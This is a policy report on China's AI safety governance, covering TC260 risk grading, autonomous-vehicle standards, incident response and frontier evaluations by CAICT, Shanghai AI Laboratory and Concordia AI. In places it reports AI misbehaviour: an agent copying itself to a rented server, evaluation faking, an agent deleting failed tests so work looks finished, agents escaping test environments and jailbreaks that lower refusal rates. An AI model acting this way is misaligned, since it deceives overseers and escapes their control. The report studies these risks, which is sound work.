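If the company changed the design so that the agent only recommended a dose, and a trained operator checked it and adjusted the pumps, the physical risk might fall to "relatively serious". Without access to the pumps, the agent would also be less useful to an attacker. If no other risk was higher, the application would drop two levels. China Briefing expects companies to design products for a particular level in this way, because changing them later would cost more.

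That incentive is useful if the human actually checks the system's recommendations. But an operator who has to approve 300 of them in a shift will probably stop reading them, and the company would then have a lower grade without a safer system. A good assessor would include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the operator approved.

### Why the method fits frontier risk poorly

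The draft depends on estimates of probability, which are hardest to make for events that have never happened. A waterworks has decades of records on broken pumps and bad sensors, but nobody has comparable records on AI systems that escape human control. Experts could disagree on whether the probability is negligible or substantial, and the application's grade would depend on who assessed it. CAICT, for example, ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

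The draft also grades only applications, but some dangers come from the underlying model. If a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, it has that capability in a homework app as well as in a laboratory assistant. A grader who looked only at the homework app might rate it "general". A model not yet built into any application would have no grade. To cover these cases, TC260 would need a second scale that grades models by what they can do.

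### Expert opinion or a forecast of rules?

The first reason to treat the frameworks as expert opinion is their legal status. Wen stresses that version 3.0 is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that Beijing has opened misuse and loss of control for discussion but has not decided what it thinks about them. Lee goes further and argues that the Chinese specialists who worry about frontier risk have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, the first of which was political security.

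Sheehan and Singer defend the other interpretation. They compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework, but expect China to turn version 2.0 into technical standards and rules much faster. They also believe TC260 writes mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later, although it also publishes an English translation, which suggests a foreign audience.

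TC260 has released every version of the framework in the second or third week of September. The release of version 3.0 shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 is therefore not evidence of a diplomatic purpose either.

What happened after the first two versions is a better test.

| Subject | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | A mandatory standard in 2025 | Binding, but TC260 began this work before version 1.0 |
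| Risk grading | A call for drafters ten days after version 2.0, then the July 2026 draft | A recommended standard in preparation |
| Emotional dependence on AI | Regulations on human-like services in April 2026 | Binding |
| Agents that get out of control | Joint guidelines in May 2026 and work on a mandatory standard | Guidance, with binding rules in preparation |
| Knowledge of weapons | No dedicated test in GB/T 45654 and no place among TC260's 2026 priorities | No specific requirement |

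The grading standard is the clearest evidence for the forecasting view, because its basic idea comes directly from version 2.0 of the framework. The labeling standard is weaker evidence than Sheehan and Singer suggest. TC260 had begun work on labels before the first framework, so it would probably have written that standard anyway.

The May 2026 guidelines on agents tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This language is close to that of TC260's frameworks. But the spread of OpenClaw had alarmed officials only weeks earlier, and it may have influenced the guidelines more than anything TC260 had written.

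TC260's clearest failure is on weapons. It warned about them in both versions of its framework, but it did not restore its earlier advice on them to GB/T 45654, whose final text came out after version 1.0. National plans for AI standards did mention frontier risks after version 1.0, as Concordia AI noted in early 2025, but no project title on WG9's first agenda included loss of control.

TC260's guide to emergency response, published a week after version 2.0, did not explicitly address frontier risks either, according to AI Safety in China.

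TC260's frameworks have predicted rules best where a risk already affected ordinary users and a regulator had a way to act on it. Emotional dependence meets both conditions because millions of people use companion chatbots and the CAC already supervises the companies that offer them. Biological misuse meets neither, as it has caused no public disaster in China that would force officials to respond, and the standard companies use for filing has no dedicated test for it.

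The mandatory agent standard will be an early test of version 3.0, because the draft standard already requires human intervention and emergency shutdown. If the final text also requires companies to prove that an agent cannot disable its own off switch, TC260 will have made one of the examples in its box enforceable.

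## How do industrial safety and emergency-response practices reach AI?

TC260 is still drafting its mandatory standard for software agents, but China already has mandatory standards for AI that drives cars. MIIT announced two in summer 2026. One covers driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The other covers automated driving, where the system does all the driving under set conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car signals, and at Level 4, the car must reach safety without help.

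### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Both standards build on older work in car safety. GB/T 34590, the Chinese version of ISO 26262, applies functional safety to a car's electronics. For each hazard, engineers ask how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The answers give a grade from A to D. A fault that could make the steering turn sharply at motorway speed would be graded D, which requires the strictest design process.

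GB/T 43267, the Chinese version of ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when every part works but the system isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera system that learned mostly from pictures of upright pedestrians might miss someone crouching to tie a shoe. The standard also covers misuse that the maker should have expected, such as a driver falling asleep. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, for example low sun or a wet road. They then improve the system, restrict where it can operate or warn the driver.

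Neural networks make this second kind of hazard more common, because nobody writes down in advance everything the network should recognise. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online catalogue, lists two further standards in preparation. One sets out a method for assessing hazards that arise without a fault, and the other applies both disciplines to automated driving.

A 2023 guide from MIIT and three other ministries also required carmakers in a trial of automated cars on public roads to have full-time staff for functional safety, hazards that arise without a fault, cybersecurity and software updates.

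### The crash before the new rules

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on. The system warned of an obstacle and began to brake, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier within a few seconds of the warning. In April MIIT told carmakers to test such systems thoroughly, define their limits and stop exaggerating what they can do.

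MIIT's draft standard for driver assistance followed in September and closely matches the circumstances of the crash. It requires makers to explain how their systems deal with roadworks. It also cites standards for roadwork signs, crash barrels and plastic barriers, the equipment a test track would need to stage a roadworks scene.

The spread of combined driver assistance was probably a reason too. By 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had it, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). MIIT's published explanation of the automated driving standard cites the industry's rapid development, so the crash more plausibly led to the driver-assistance rules than to that standard.

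### What the maker of a driver-assistance system has to show

The September draft, MIIT's *Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025), combines track tests, drives on public roads and an inspection of the maker's documents. In the documents, the maker describes:

- the roads, traffic, weather and speeds for which it designed the system
- which of these limits the car can detect, and how it then warns the driver
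- which limits the car cannot detect, and why it is still safe
- the measures that keep the car safe both when something fails and when nothing has failed

The third item is the most demanding. A car's camera may recognise a tunnel but not black ice, so the carmaker would have to explain what protects people when the car reaches an icy bend. If the explanation relies on simulations, inspectors also check whether the simulations are credible.

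Much of the draft concerns the driver, because people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Above 10 km/h, the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. If it loses track of the driver's eyes, it must not start a lane change or any other manoeuvre that takes it out of its lane. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops in a suitable place. The system will not start until the driver has completed training on it and the data recorder is ready.

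MIIT requires only one run of each track test, so the tests are weaker evidence than they may appear. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A car that failed to stop for a barrier half the time would have a 50 percent chance of passing that test. The track tests can expose a bad system, but most of the evidence that a system is good has to come from the documents.

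The draft words some requirements as aims, including obeying traffic rules. If outside circumstances prevent the car from meeting an aim during a road test, inspectors decide from the maker's documents whether it complies. This is reasonable when, say, a lorry blocks the lane, but it relies on inspectors being able to tell whether the maker's explanation is sound or just an excuse.

The final standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). Its requirements include user training, data recording and "safety guarantees" (AutoTechInsight, 2026, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*).

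### Does automated driving need a safety case?

The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) notes that China had conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025, so the technology was already moving toward customers.

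Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), which reprints MIIT's explanation, describes three checks:

1. Inspectors assess whether the company can manage safety from design to use on the road.
2. They examine the safety file for the particular product.
3. Independent testing organisations confirm the results on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

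Some English translations call the file a "safety file", while Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) calls it a "safety case". The difference matters because a company can fill a file with test reports without arguing that they show the car is safe. In its explanation, MIIT says that inspectors check whether the file is complete and robust, but it does not mention an argument.

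A new United Nations regulation on automated driving is more explicit. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must submit a structured safety case with claims, arguments and supporting evidence. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, MIIT states that the Chinese standard fully covers the UN regulation's core technical requirements. If so, Chinese manufacturers also need a substantive safety case, even if it goes by another name. How strictly inspectors review the first submissions will show whether this requirement is enforced.

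The safety case also matters because of how safe the car has to be. It must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). If such a person has one injury crash every two million kilometres, then by the rule of three the car would need to drive about six million kilometres without an injury crash to show that it is as safe.

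Local trials cover much shorter distances. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, generally requires 15,000 kilometres of local road testing before a company may test without anyone in the driver's seat. Completing that distance without a crash shows only that the car crashes less than about once every 5,000 kilometres. That limit is 400 times the imagined careful driver's crash rate, so the test can't show that the car meets the national benchmark, though it is useful for finding obvious faults. Simulation can add many more kilometres if the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

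### What happens after a car is on the road

Since no approval test can cover everything, regulators also plan to learn from cars in use. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes a mandatory standard, still being drafted, under which cars and their makers would send data on safety events to a national supervision platform. A separate standard on data recorders for automated driving has been in force since January 2026.

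Local rules are already more specific about emergencies. In Shanghai, if a driverless test car gets stuck, its operator must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Testing there also stops after certain serious crashes. In Pingshan, companies must make a first report of a crash within 12 hours, or within one hour if the outcome is serious.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would give carmakers a further reason to keep good records. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the automated system had nothing to do with the violation. Authorities could also suspend a system that poses a safety risk or order a recall. Nothing comparable applies to general-purpose AI models. Developers have to assess a model before release, but no national platform collects reports of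 its near misses.

### Factories and robots

Chinese factories follow GB/T 20438, the national version of IEC 61508, for functional safety. TC124, the national committee for industrial measurement and control, is responsible for the standard. The international committees for AI and for functional safety jointly developed ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on using AI in safety functions. CESI runs the Chinese counterpart of the international AI committee, so China is linked to this work through an AI standards body as well as TC124.

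The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes between uses of AI. An AI program that helps design a safety valve's controller needs less scrutiny than one that decides when to close the valve, because engineers can check the design before anyone relies on it. A large language model in direct control of the valve would probably fall into Class III. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements as well as advice.

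Cutting the power in an emergency, one of the oldest rules in machine safety, can be dangerous with humanoid robots. When the power is cut, a robot arm bolted to the floor brakes and stands still, but a two-legged robot falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the emergency stop. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Shanghai's draft standard on humanoids' mean time between failures would not reveal the danger of a fall after an emergency stop.

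### How China grades accidents

Chinese officials grade workplace accidents by the damage, using four levels set out in a 2007 State Council regulation. An accident gets the highest level it reaches on any single measure of damage.

| Level | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 to 100 million yuan |
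| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 to 50 million yuan |
| General | Up to 2 | Up to 9 | Under 10 million yuan |

An accident's level determines who investigates it, from the county government for a general accident to the State Council for an especially major one. The head of the company has one hour to report the accident to local officials, and each level of government then has two hours to inform the next. TC260 uses the names of the four accident levels for the top four levels of its scale for grading AI applications, and adds "low" below them.

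Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a subject for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response for AI at a Politburo study session.

### TC260's guide to AI incidents

TC260's September 2025 practice guide applies this system to generative AI services. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Examples in *AI Safety in China* include large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, at the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data, at the second-highest.

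The guide mainly covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, including data leaks, poisoned training data and model tampering. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents. If an AI service teaches people how to hack, that counts as a content incident.

Under the guide, if a chatbot starts to reveal other customers' medical records, automatic monitoring should raise an alarm and the company's response team should classify the incident. The team should then activate its plan, suspend the service if necessary, and notify the regulator if the incident is significant. Afterwards, the company should investigate, perhaps retrain the model, and add what it has learned to its plans and tests. It should also train staff and hold regular drills.

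The main difficulty for frontier risk is that the grades measure damage. Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server, and an engineer notices and deletes the copy an hour later. No service stops, no data leaks and the public notices nothing. The company could give the incident the lowest grade or not count it, even though it would be one of the most important warnings the company ever received. A scale for AI incidents would therefore need a separate criterion for what the system tried to do or how close it came to escaping control.

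### The case for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues want to fill this gap before an emergency occurs. They define an AI catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes, not fire escapes. TC260's guide follows the four phases of emergency work in China's Emergency Response Law. The table compares the guide with the additions Zhang and colleagues propose.

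| Phase | TC260's guide | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Response teams, escalation procedures, training and drills | Precautions tied to thresholds of dangerous capability, and sharing of threat information between companies |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring of inputs, outputs, model parameters and traffic | Regular tests of dangerous capabilities, and checks by computing providers for models that copy themselves |
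| Response and rescue | Classifying the incident, containing it and reporting it | Restricting a dangerous model inside the company as well as for the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audits and revised plans | Investigations that don't seek to blame anyone, and exercises based on near misses |

They concentrate on the first two phases. In its frontier safety policy, a company would plan precautions for several capabilities that its current model does not yet have, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. It would then test its models regularly, much as seismologists monitor the ground for signs of an earthquake. An advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about how soon a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it appears.

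Zhang and colleagues, like Ng, would build on the existing filing procedure. They would have it also require a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risk. Either developers, as in California, or the regulator might set the thresholds. A future AI law could give these requirements a firmer legal basis.

Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, made a voluntary promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. In all, eight of the summit's twenty signatories broke the promise, including companies outside China. Published commitments can also be withdrawn. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The paper uses this case to argue for binding rules.

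The proposal is meant to reduce risk throughout research and development, but the filing requirement does not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. To cover them, regulators would have to require filing when training begins or when a model first reaches a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that capability tests find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, and that companies that audit themselves may report too little. Their proposal does less for response and recovery. If a model escaped, officials would need to know which computing providers to call and who has the authority to shut down their machines. TC260's guide is poorly suited to settling those questions because it addresses companies that offer AI services.

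### Which of these communities work on general-purpose models

Cyberattack responders have moved furthest into this work. TC260 adapted its AI incident guide from cybersecurity practice, and a CNCERT official is a vice-chair of WG9. As the AI agent OpenClaw spread, the AI Industry Alliance gave organisations ordinary incident-response advice, which was to set up real-time monitoring and shut down any risk as soon as they discovered it.

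Car engineers are learning to assess large neural networks, but only those in vehicles. On 10 November 2026 the automotive standards committee released six draft guidance documents on AI in cars for comment. Two concern "end-to-end" systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Such models, like chatbots, have few intermediate steps that an engineer can inspect. The other drafts cover information security, data security, testing of AI driving systems, and risk assessment and governance. None of the six would be binding, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

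The machinery and factory safety committees have no visible role in the rules for general-purpose models. Neither TC260's AI incident guide nor its list of priorities for 2026 refers companies to the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, although that standard describes some agent failures well. Zhang and colleagues recount that CNCERT's OpenClaw warning gave the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes emails or core production data, which can happen without anything breaking. Under the September 2025 draft, a carmaker with a comparable weakness would have to describe it, explain how the system stays safe and let an inspector check the explanation, but agent developers have no such duty yet.

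## What do state-backed laboratories test for, and what have they found?

Developers of general-purpose models in China give test results to the CAC when they file a service, but the CAC publishes only the names of the services that pass. Most public evidence therefore comes from laboratories that run their own tests. The two main state-backed ones are the MIIT think tank CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9. CAICT has mostly tested for problems that customers and regulators already face, while Shanghai AI Laboratory has concentrated on frontier risk.

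### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. The first version covered the content a model produces, its resistance to users who try to trick it, and the safety of products built on it.

Many Chinese benchmarks are neglected after their launch. In 2025 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding checked three for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found little follow-through. One was Flames, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University built to test models' values. Ding thought CAICT's benchmark was clearly the best of the three for regular updates, but even CAICT did less than it had planned. Concordia AI points out that CAICT published results during 2025 only on hallucination and the security of coding models.

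Version 2.0 came out on 10 February 2026 and added three subjects:

- frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control, "self-awareness" and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them

Self-awareness is an odd choice for a safety test. According to AI Safety in China, a November 2025 CAICT report supported its concern about self-awareness with a case in which AI agents communicated in a non-human language, but two programs can exchange a compact code without being aware of anything. Deception is easier to test because an evaluator can compare a model's account of its actions with what it did.

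### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most detailed public results are on models that write software. It warned that such models could make large cyberattacks possible without human operators. It tested 15 open-source models, released initial results in July 2025, and published the full results that November.

The testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code. They looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as malware. CAICT then put each model in one of four risk classes.

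| Risk class | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Writing code from a description was the most dangerous task. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7 percent of the time. They also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT considered that task less open to misuse.

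The rate for a single attempt understates what an attacker who tries repeatedly can do. If attempts were independent, a beginner who tried ten times would have a 98 percent chance of getting working attack code at least once, and a 63 percent chance of getting code that needed no changes. The odds of a successful attack would be lower, because the attacker would still need a target with the right vulnerability.

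The filing standard, GB/T 45654, sets a 95 percent mark for questions a model should refuse, but it doesn't specify how hard testers should try to trick the model. Given these low refusal rates, a model could plausibly pass that test and still answer such questions for a determined user.

### Results without names

CAICT named the developers whose models it tested but not the rating each model received, so a business choosing a coding assistant can't tell which two models to avoid. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), nine of the 15 models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. Only four of the 15 were rated better than "medium" risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high.

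Anonymity may help CAICT recruit companies that might otherwise refuse to take part. This is a weaker reason to anonymize open-source models, which anyone can download and test without the maker's permission.

Some of CAICT's other results are hard to use because details are missing. For example, CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200 percent more harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether harmful output tripled from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 30 percent to 90 percent.

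CAICT named DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with the financial technology company Ant Group. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 6 percent of these reasoning texts touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this content. In a Chinese content test, "sensitive" can mean politically awkward as well as dangerous.

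The same report covers a fault that a reliability engineer would recognise. Researchers at Peking University found that random characters, or a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree (a structure in computer science), could make R1 reason endlessly. An attacker who sent many such questions could tie up a company's computers without breaking any component or obtaining anything harmful.

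### Has CAICT run its frontier tests?

In the first results after version 2.0, CAICT found that agents running on a user's own device seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might refuse to write a threat but agree to send the user's contact list to a stranger. A good score on content is therefore weak evidence that an agent's actions are safe.

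In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a larger round of tests. It planned to run them in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. The tests that ChinAI picks out from the announcement include:

- the security of coding models
- the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- the security of AI smartphones
- automated tests using agents
- how much of a coding job AI does by itself

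Concordia AI found that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0, and it could not tell when CAICT would test systematically for the new frontier risks. The benchmark now includes deception, loss of control and help with weapons, but no CAICT results on these subjects are publicly known for any model.

Because registration is voluntary, companies that expect a certificate have a reason to sign up, and companies with weak products can stay away. The average result may therefore be better than it would be across the whole market.

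### Why the tests emphasise law and politics

In its November 2025 report, CAICT wrote that Chinese and foreign evaluators use similar methods, but foreign evaluators concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

Chinese regulators create much of this demand. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described the authorities as concerned mainly with information security and political content, rather than catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes human control. A company that needs a filing number has a reason to pay for a test of political content, but no comparable reason to pay for a test of whether its model would help make a nerve agent.

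American specialists and Chinese officials also disagree about what to test. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, explains that American specialists ask what a model could do in anyone's hands, while Chinese rules apply to the service that a company builds around it. The largest models need so much hardware that few people can run them at home, so Chinese officials focus on the company that runs them. This approach makes sense for protecting a vulnerable teenager from a chatbot, but it works less well against a state or a criminal group that can rent the hardware abroad.

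CAICT's priorities also matter, since it considers loss of control unlikely in the near term. It is harder to explain why the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory begins with the risks that CAICT has left for later. It wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework uses two thresholds for each risk. A red line marks a level of risk that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning. Together they create three zones:

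- **Green:** developers can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** they need stronger safeguards and should control who uses the model and how.
- **Red:** they should suspend development, deployment or both.

To analyse a risk, evaluators consider the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. If the concern is that a model could help someone make a toxin, the environment might be a public chatbot, the source a malicious user, and the capability an ability to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. Restricting the same model to vetted chemists would lower the risk without changing the capability. CAICT's classes for coding models don't separate these factors as clearly.

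The framework is based on Zhou's idea that developers should follow a "45-degree line" on a graph of capability against safety, matching each gain in capability with an equal gain in safety. This is a useful slogan, but there is no common unit for measuring capability and safety, and a model that could cause a catastrophe might need a far larger gain in safety than in capability.

In July 2025 the laboratory reported on seven kinds of risk and found that no model had crossed a red line. The report's summary gives these results for six of the seven.

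| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |

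The seventh was collusion, in which AI systems work together against people's interests. The finding that no model had crossed a red line was weakest for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory said it would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen before it could claim more.

### How quickly the results age

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to test models' hacking ability more realistically. Earlier tests often gave the model a single machine and told it the machine was vulnerable. In PACEbench, the model has to find out which of several machines it can attack, and it may need to chain several break-ins together past real defences.

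PACEbench tested seven leading models. Some could exploit a single simple vulnerability, but they did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The paper concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. PACEbench may have measured the 2025 models correctly, but a regulator who relied on its conclusion a year later would have badly underestimated the threat.

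The laboratory updated its main evaluation in February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five of the original seven risks: cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The cyberattack scenarios are now more complex. The laboratory also tested whether newly released language models can persuade other models, a risk that matters more as companies let agents negotiate with each other.

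For uncontrolled research and development, the evaluators studied what they call "mis-evolution". An agent that saves memories and builds its own tools can get worse without anyone retraining it. For example, an agent that repairs software might store deleting a failed test as a useful trick because it makes the job look finished, and then might do the same on every later job. Pre-release testing would not catch this because the agent learns the habit after release.

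Version 1.5 also contains countermeasures, which the laboratory says it tested successfully. The summary describes these and the new scenarios but does not sort the models into zones, so it is hard to tell whether models had moved closer to the red lines since July 2025. The five risks do not include biological and chemical risks, although the laboratory had been least certain about them.

The red lines are not binding. Shanghai AI Laboratory can't order a company to suspend a model, and TC260 has not turned the thresholds into a standard. As chair of WG9, Zhou is in a good position to propose such a standard, but the group's first projects were on other subjects.

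Other state researchers, mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, present another framework for evaluating frontier risk, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Several independent tests can reveal gaps in each other, as long as somebody keeps running them on new models.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI tries to do that with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It gives each model one score for capability and another for safety, then plots them against each other. A "risk index" summarises the danger in each field. A highly capable model can have a low index if its safeguards work well. This was true of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models throughout the year before the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025.

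That first report covered cyberattack, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the rise in the highest index that any model had reached over the previous year:

| Field | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50 percent |
| Biological | 38 percent |
| Cyberattack | 31 percent |
| Chemical | 17 percent |

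These figures are records, which can only rise or stay level, so they describe the worst model so far, not the typical one. Some Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, peaked early and then improved in some fields. The index is also not a probability, so a 50% rise does not necessarily mean that a disaster has become 50% more likely.

Concordia AI found that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety on loss of control had stagnated. Training a model to refuse requests for malware does little to stop an agent from breaking rules to finish an innocent task.

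Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rises in the first report were much smaller, at 17 to 50 percent. Changes to the platform could explain some of the difference, so the figures from the two versions may not be directly comparable. But one would also expect a sharp rise in a summer when agents were escaping from test environments.

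By then the platform covered 47 models and a fifth field, manipulation. The Cognitive Revolution found that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for most of the American lead over Chinese models in safety. FAR.AI, an American research organisation that tests how easily people can jailbreak models, ranks developers in much the same order. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to jailbreak, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models.

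Concordia AI publishes all this from Beijing, in Chinese and English, and names the models. CAICT's close relations with the industry are therefore a more likely reason for its anonymous results than a general ban on criticising Chinese models.

Concordia AI helped to write Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, so the two organisations may share the same mistaken assumptions. In November 2026 it also published a framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, whose models are obvious candidates for Concordia's platform. Neither relationship is a reason to reject the scores, but an outside laboratory should try to reproduce them.

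### Who writes China's frontier safety papers

Most of the methods behind these tests come from a fast-growing research community. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before May 2024. The 2026 edition counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two editions.

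Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authors about one paper in ten, which would be five or six of April's papers. The Cognitive Revolution's host guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred papers a month.

The subjects are close to those of Western researchers and far from the reliability engineers' work on power supplies and vibration. In 2024 Concordia AI noted papers on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on tests for power-seeking. Later examples include:

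- whether AI systems can copy themselves, and how likely agents are to do it
- "evaluation faking", in which a model behaves better because it has recognised a test
- benchmarks for deception
- safer models for designing proteins
- attacks on robots that combine vision, language and action
- which parts of a network produce safe behaviour

Evaluation faking could undermine the other results, including a model's place in Shanghai AI Laboratory's green zone.

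University researchers can publish tests that no customer has ordered, but they rarely have a reason to repeat the same test every three months, because journals and conferences reward new methods. China has few independent charities that could pay for routine testing. Nick Corvino writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that such groups have "basically no money", and EconoTimes found no figures for how much they receive. Commercial testers depend on clients, who mostly want help with existing rules.

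### What companies promise and what they publish

Chinese companies have made several voluntary safety promises. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The pledge on AI *anquan* followed in December 2024. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on agent safety in an effort led by the AI Industry Alliance.

These promises matter more because the law has large gaps. Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law.

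The public record of testing is thin. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the totals:

| What the developer published | Releases |
|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 |
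| A safety result for that model, but only after launch | 22 |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 |
| Nothing on safety | 813 |

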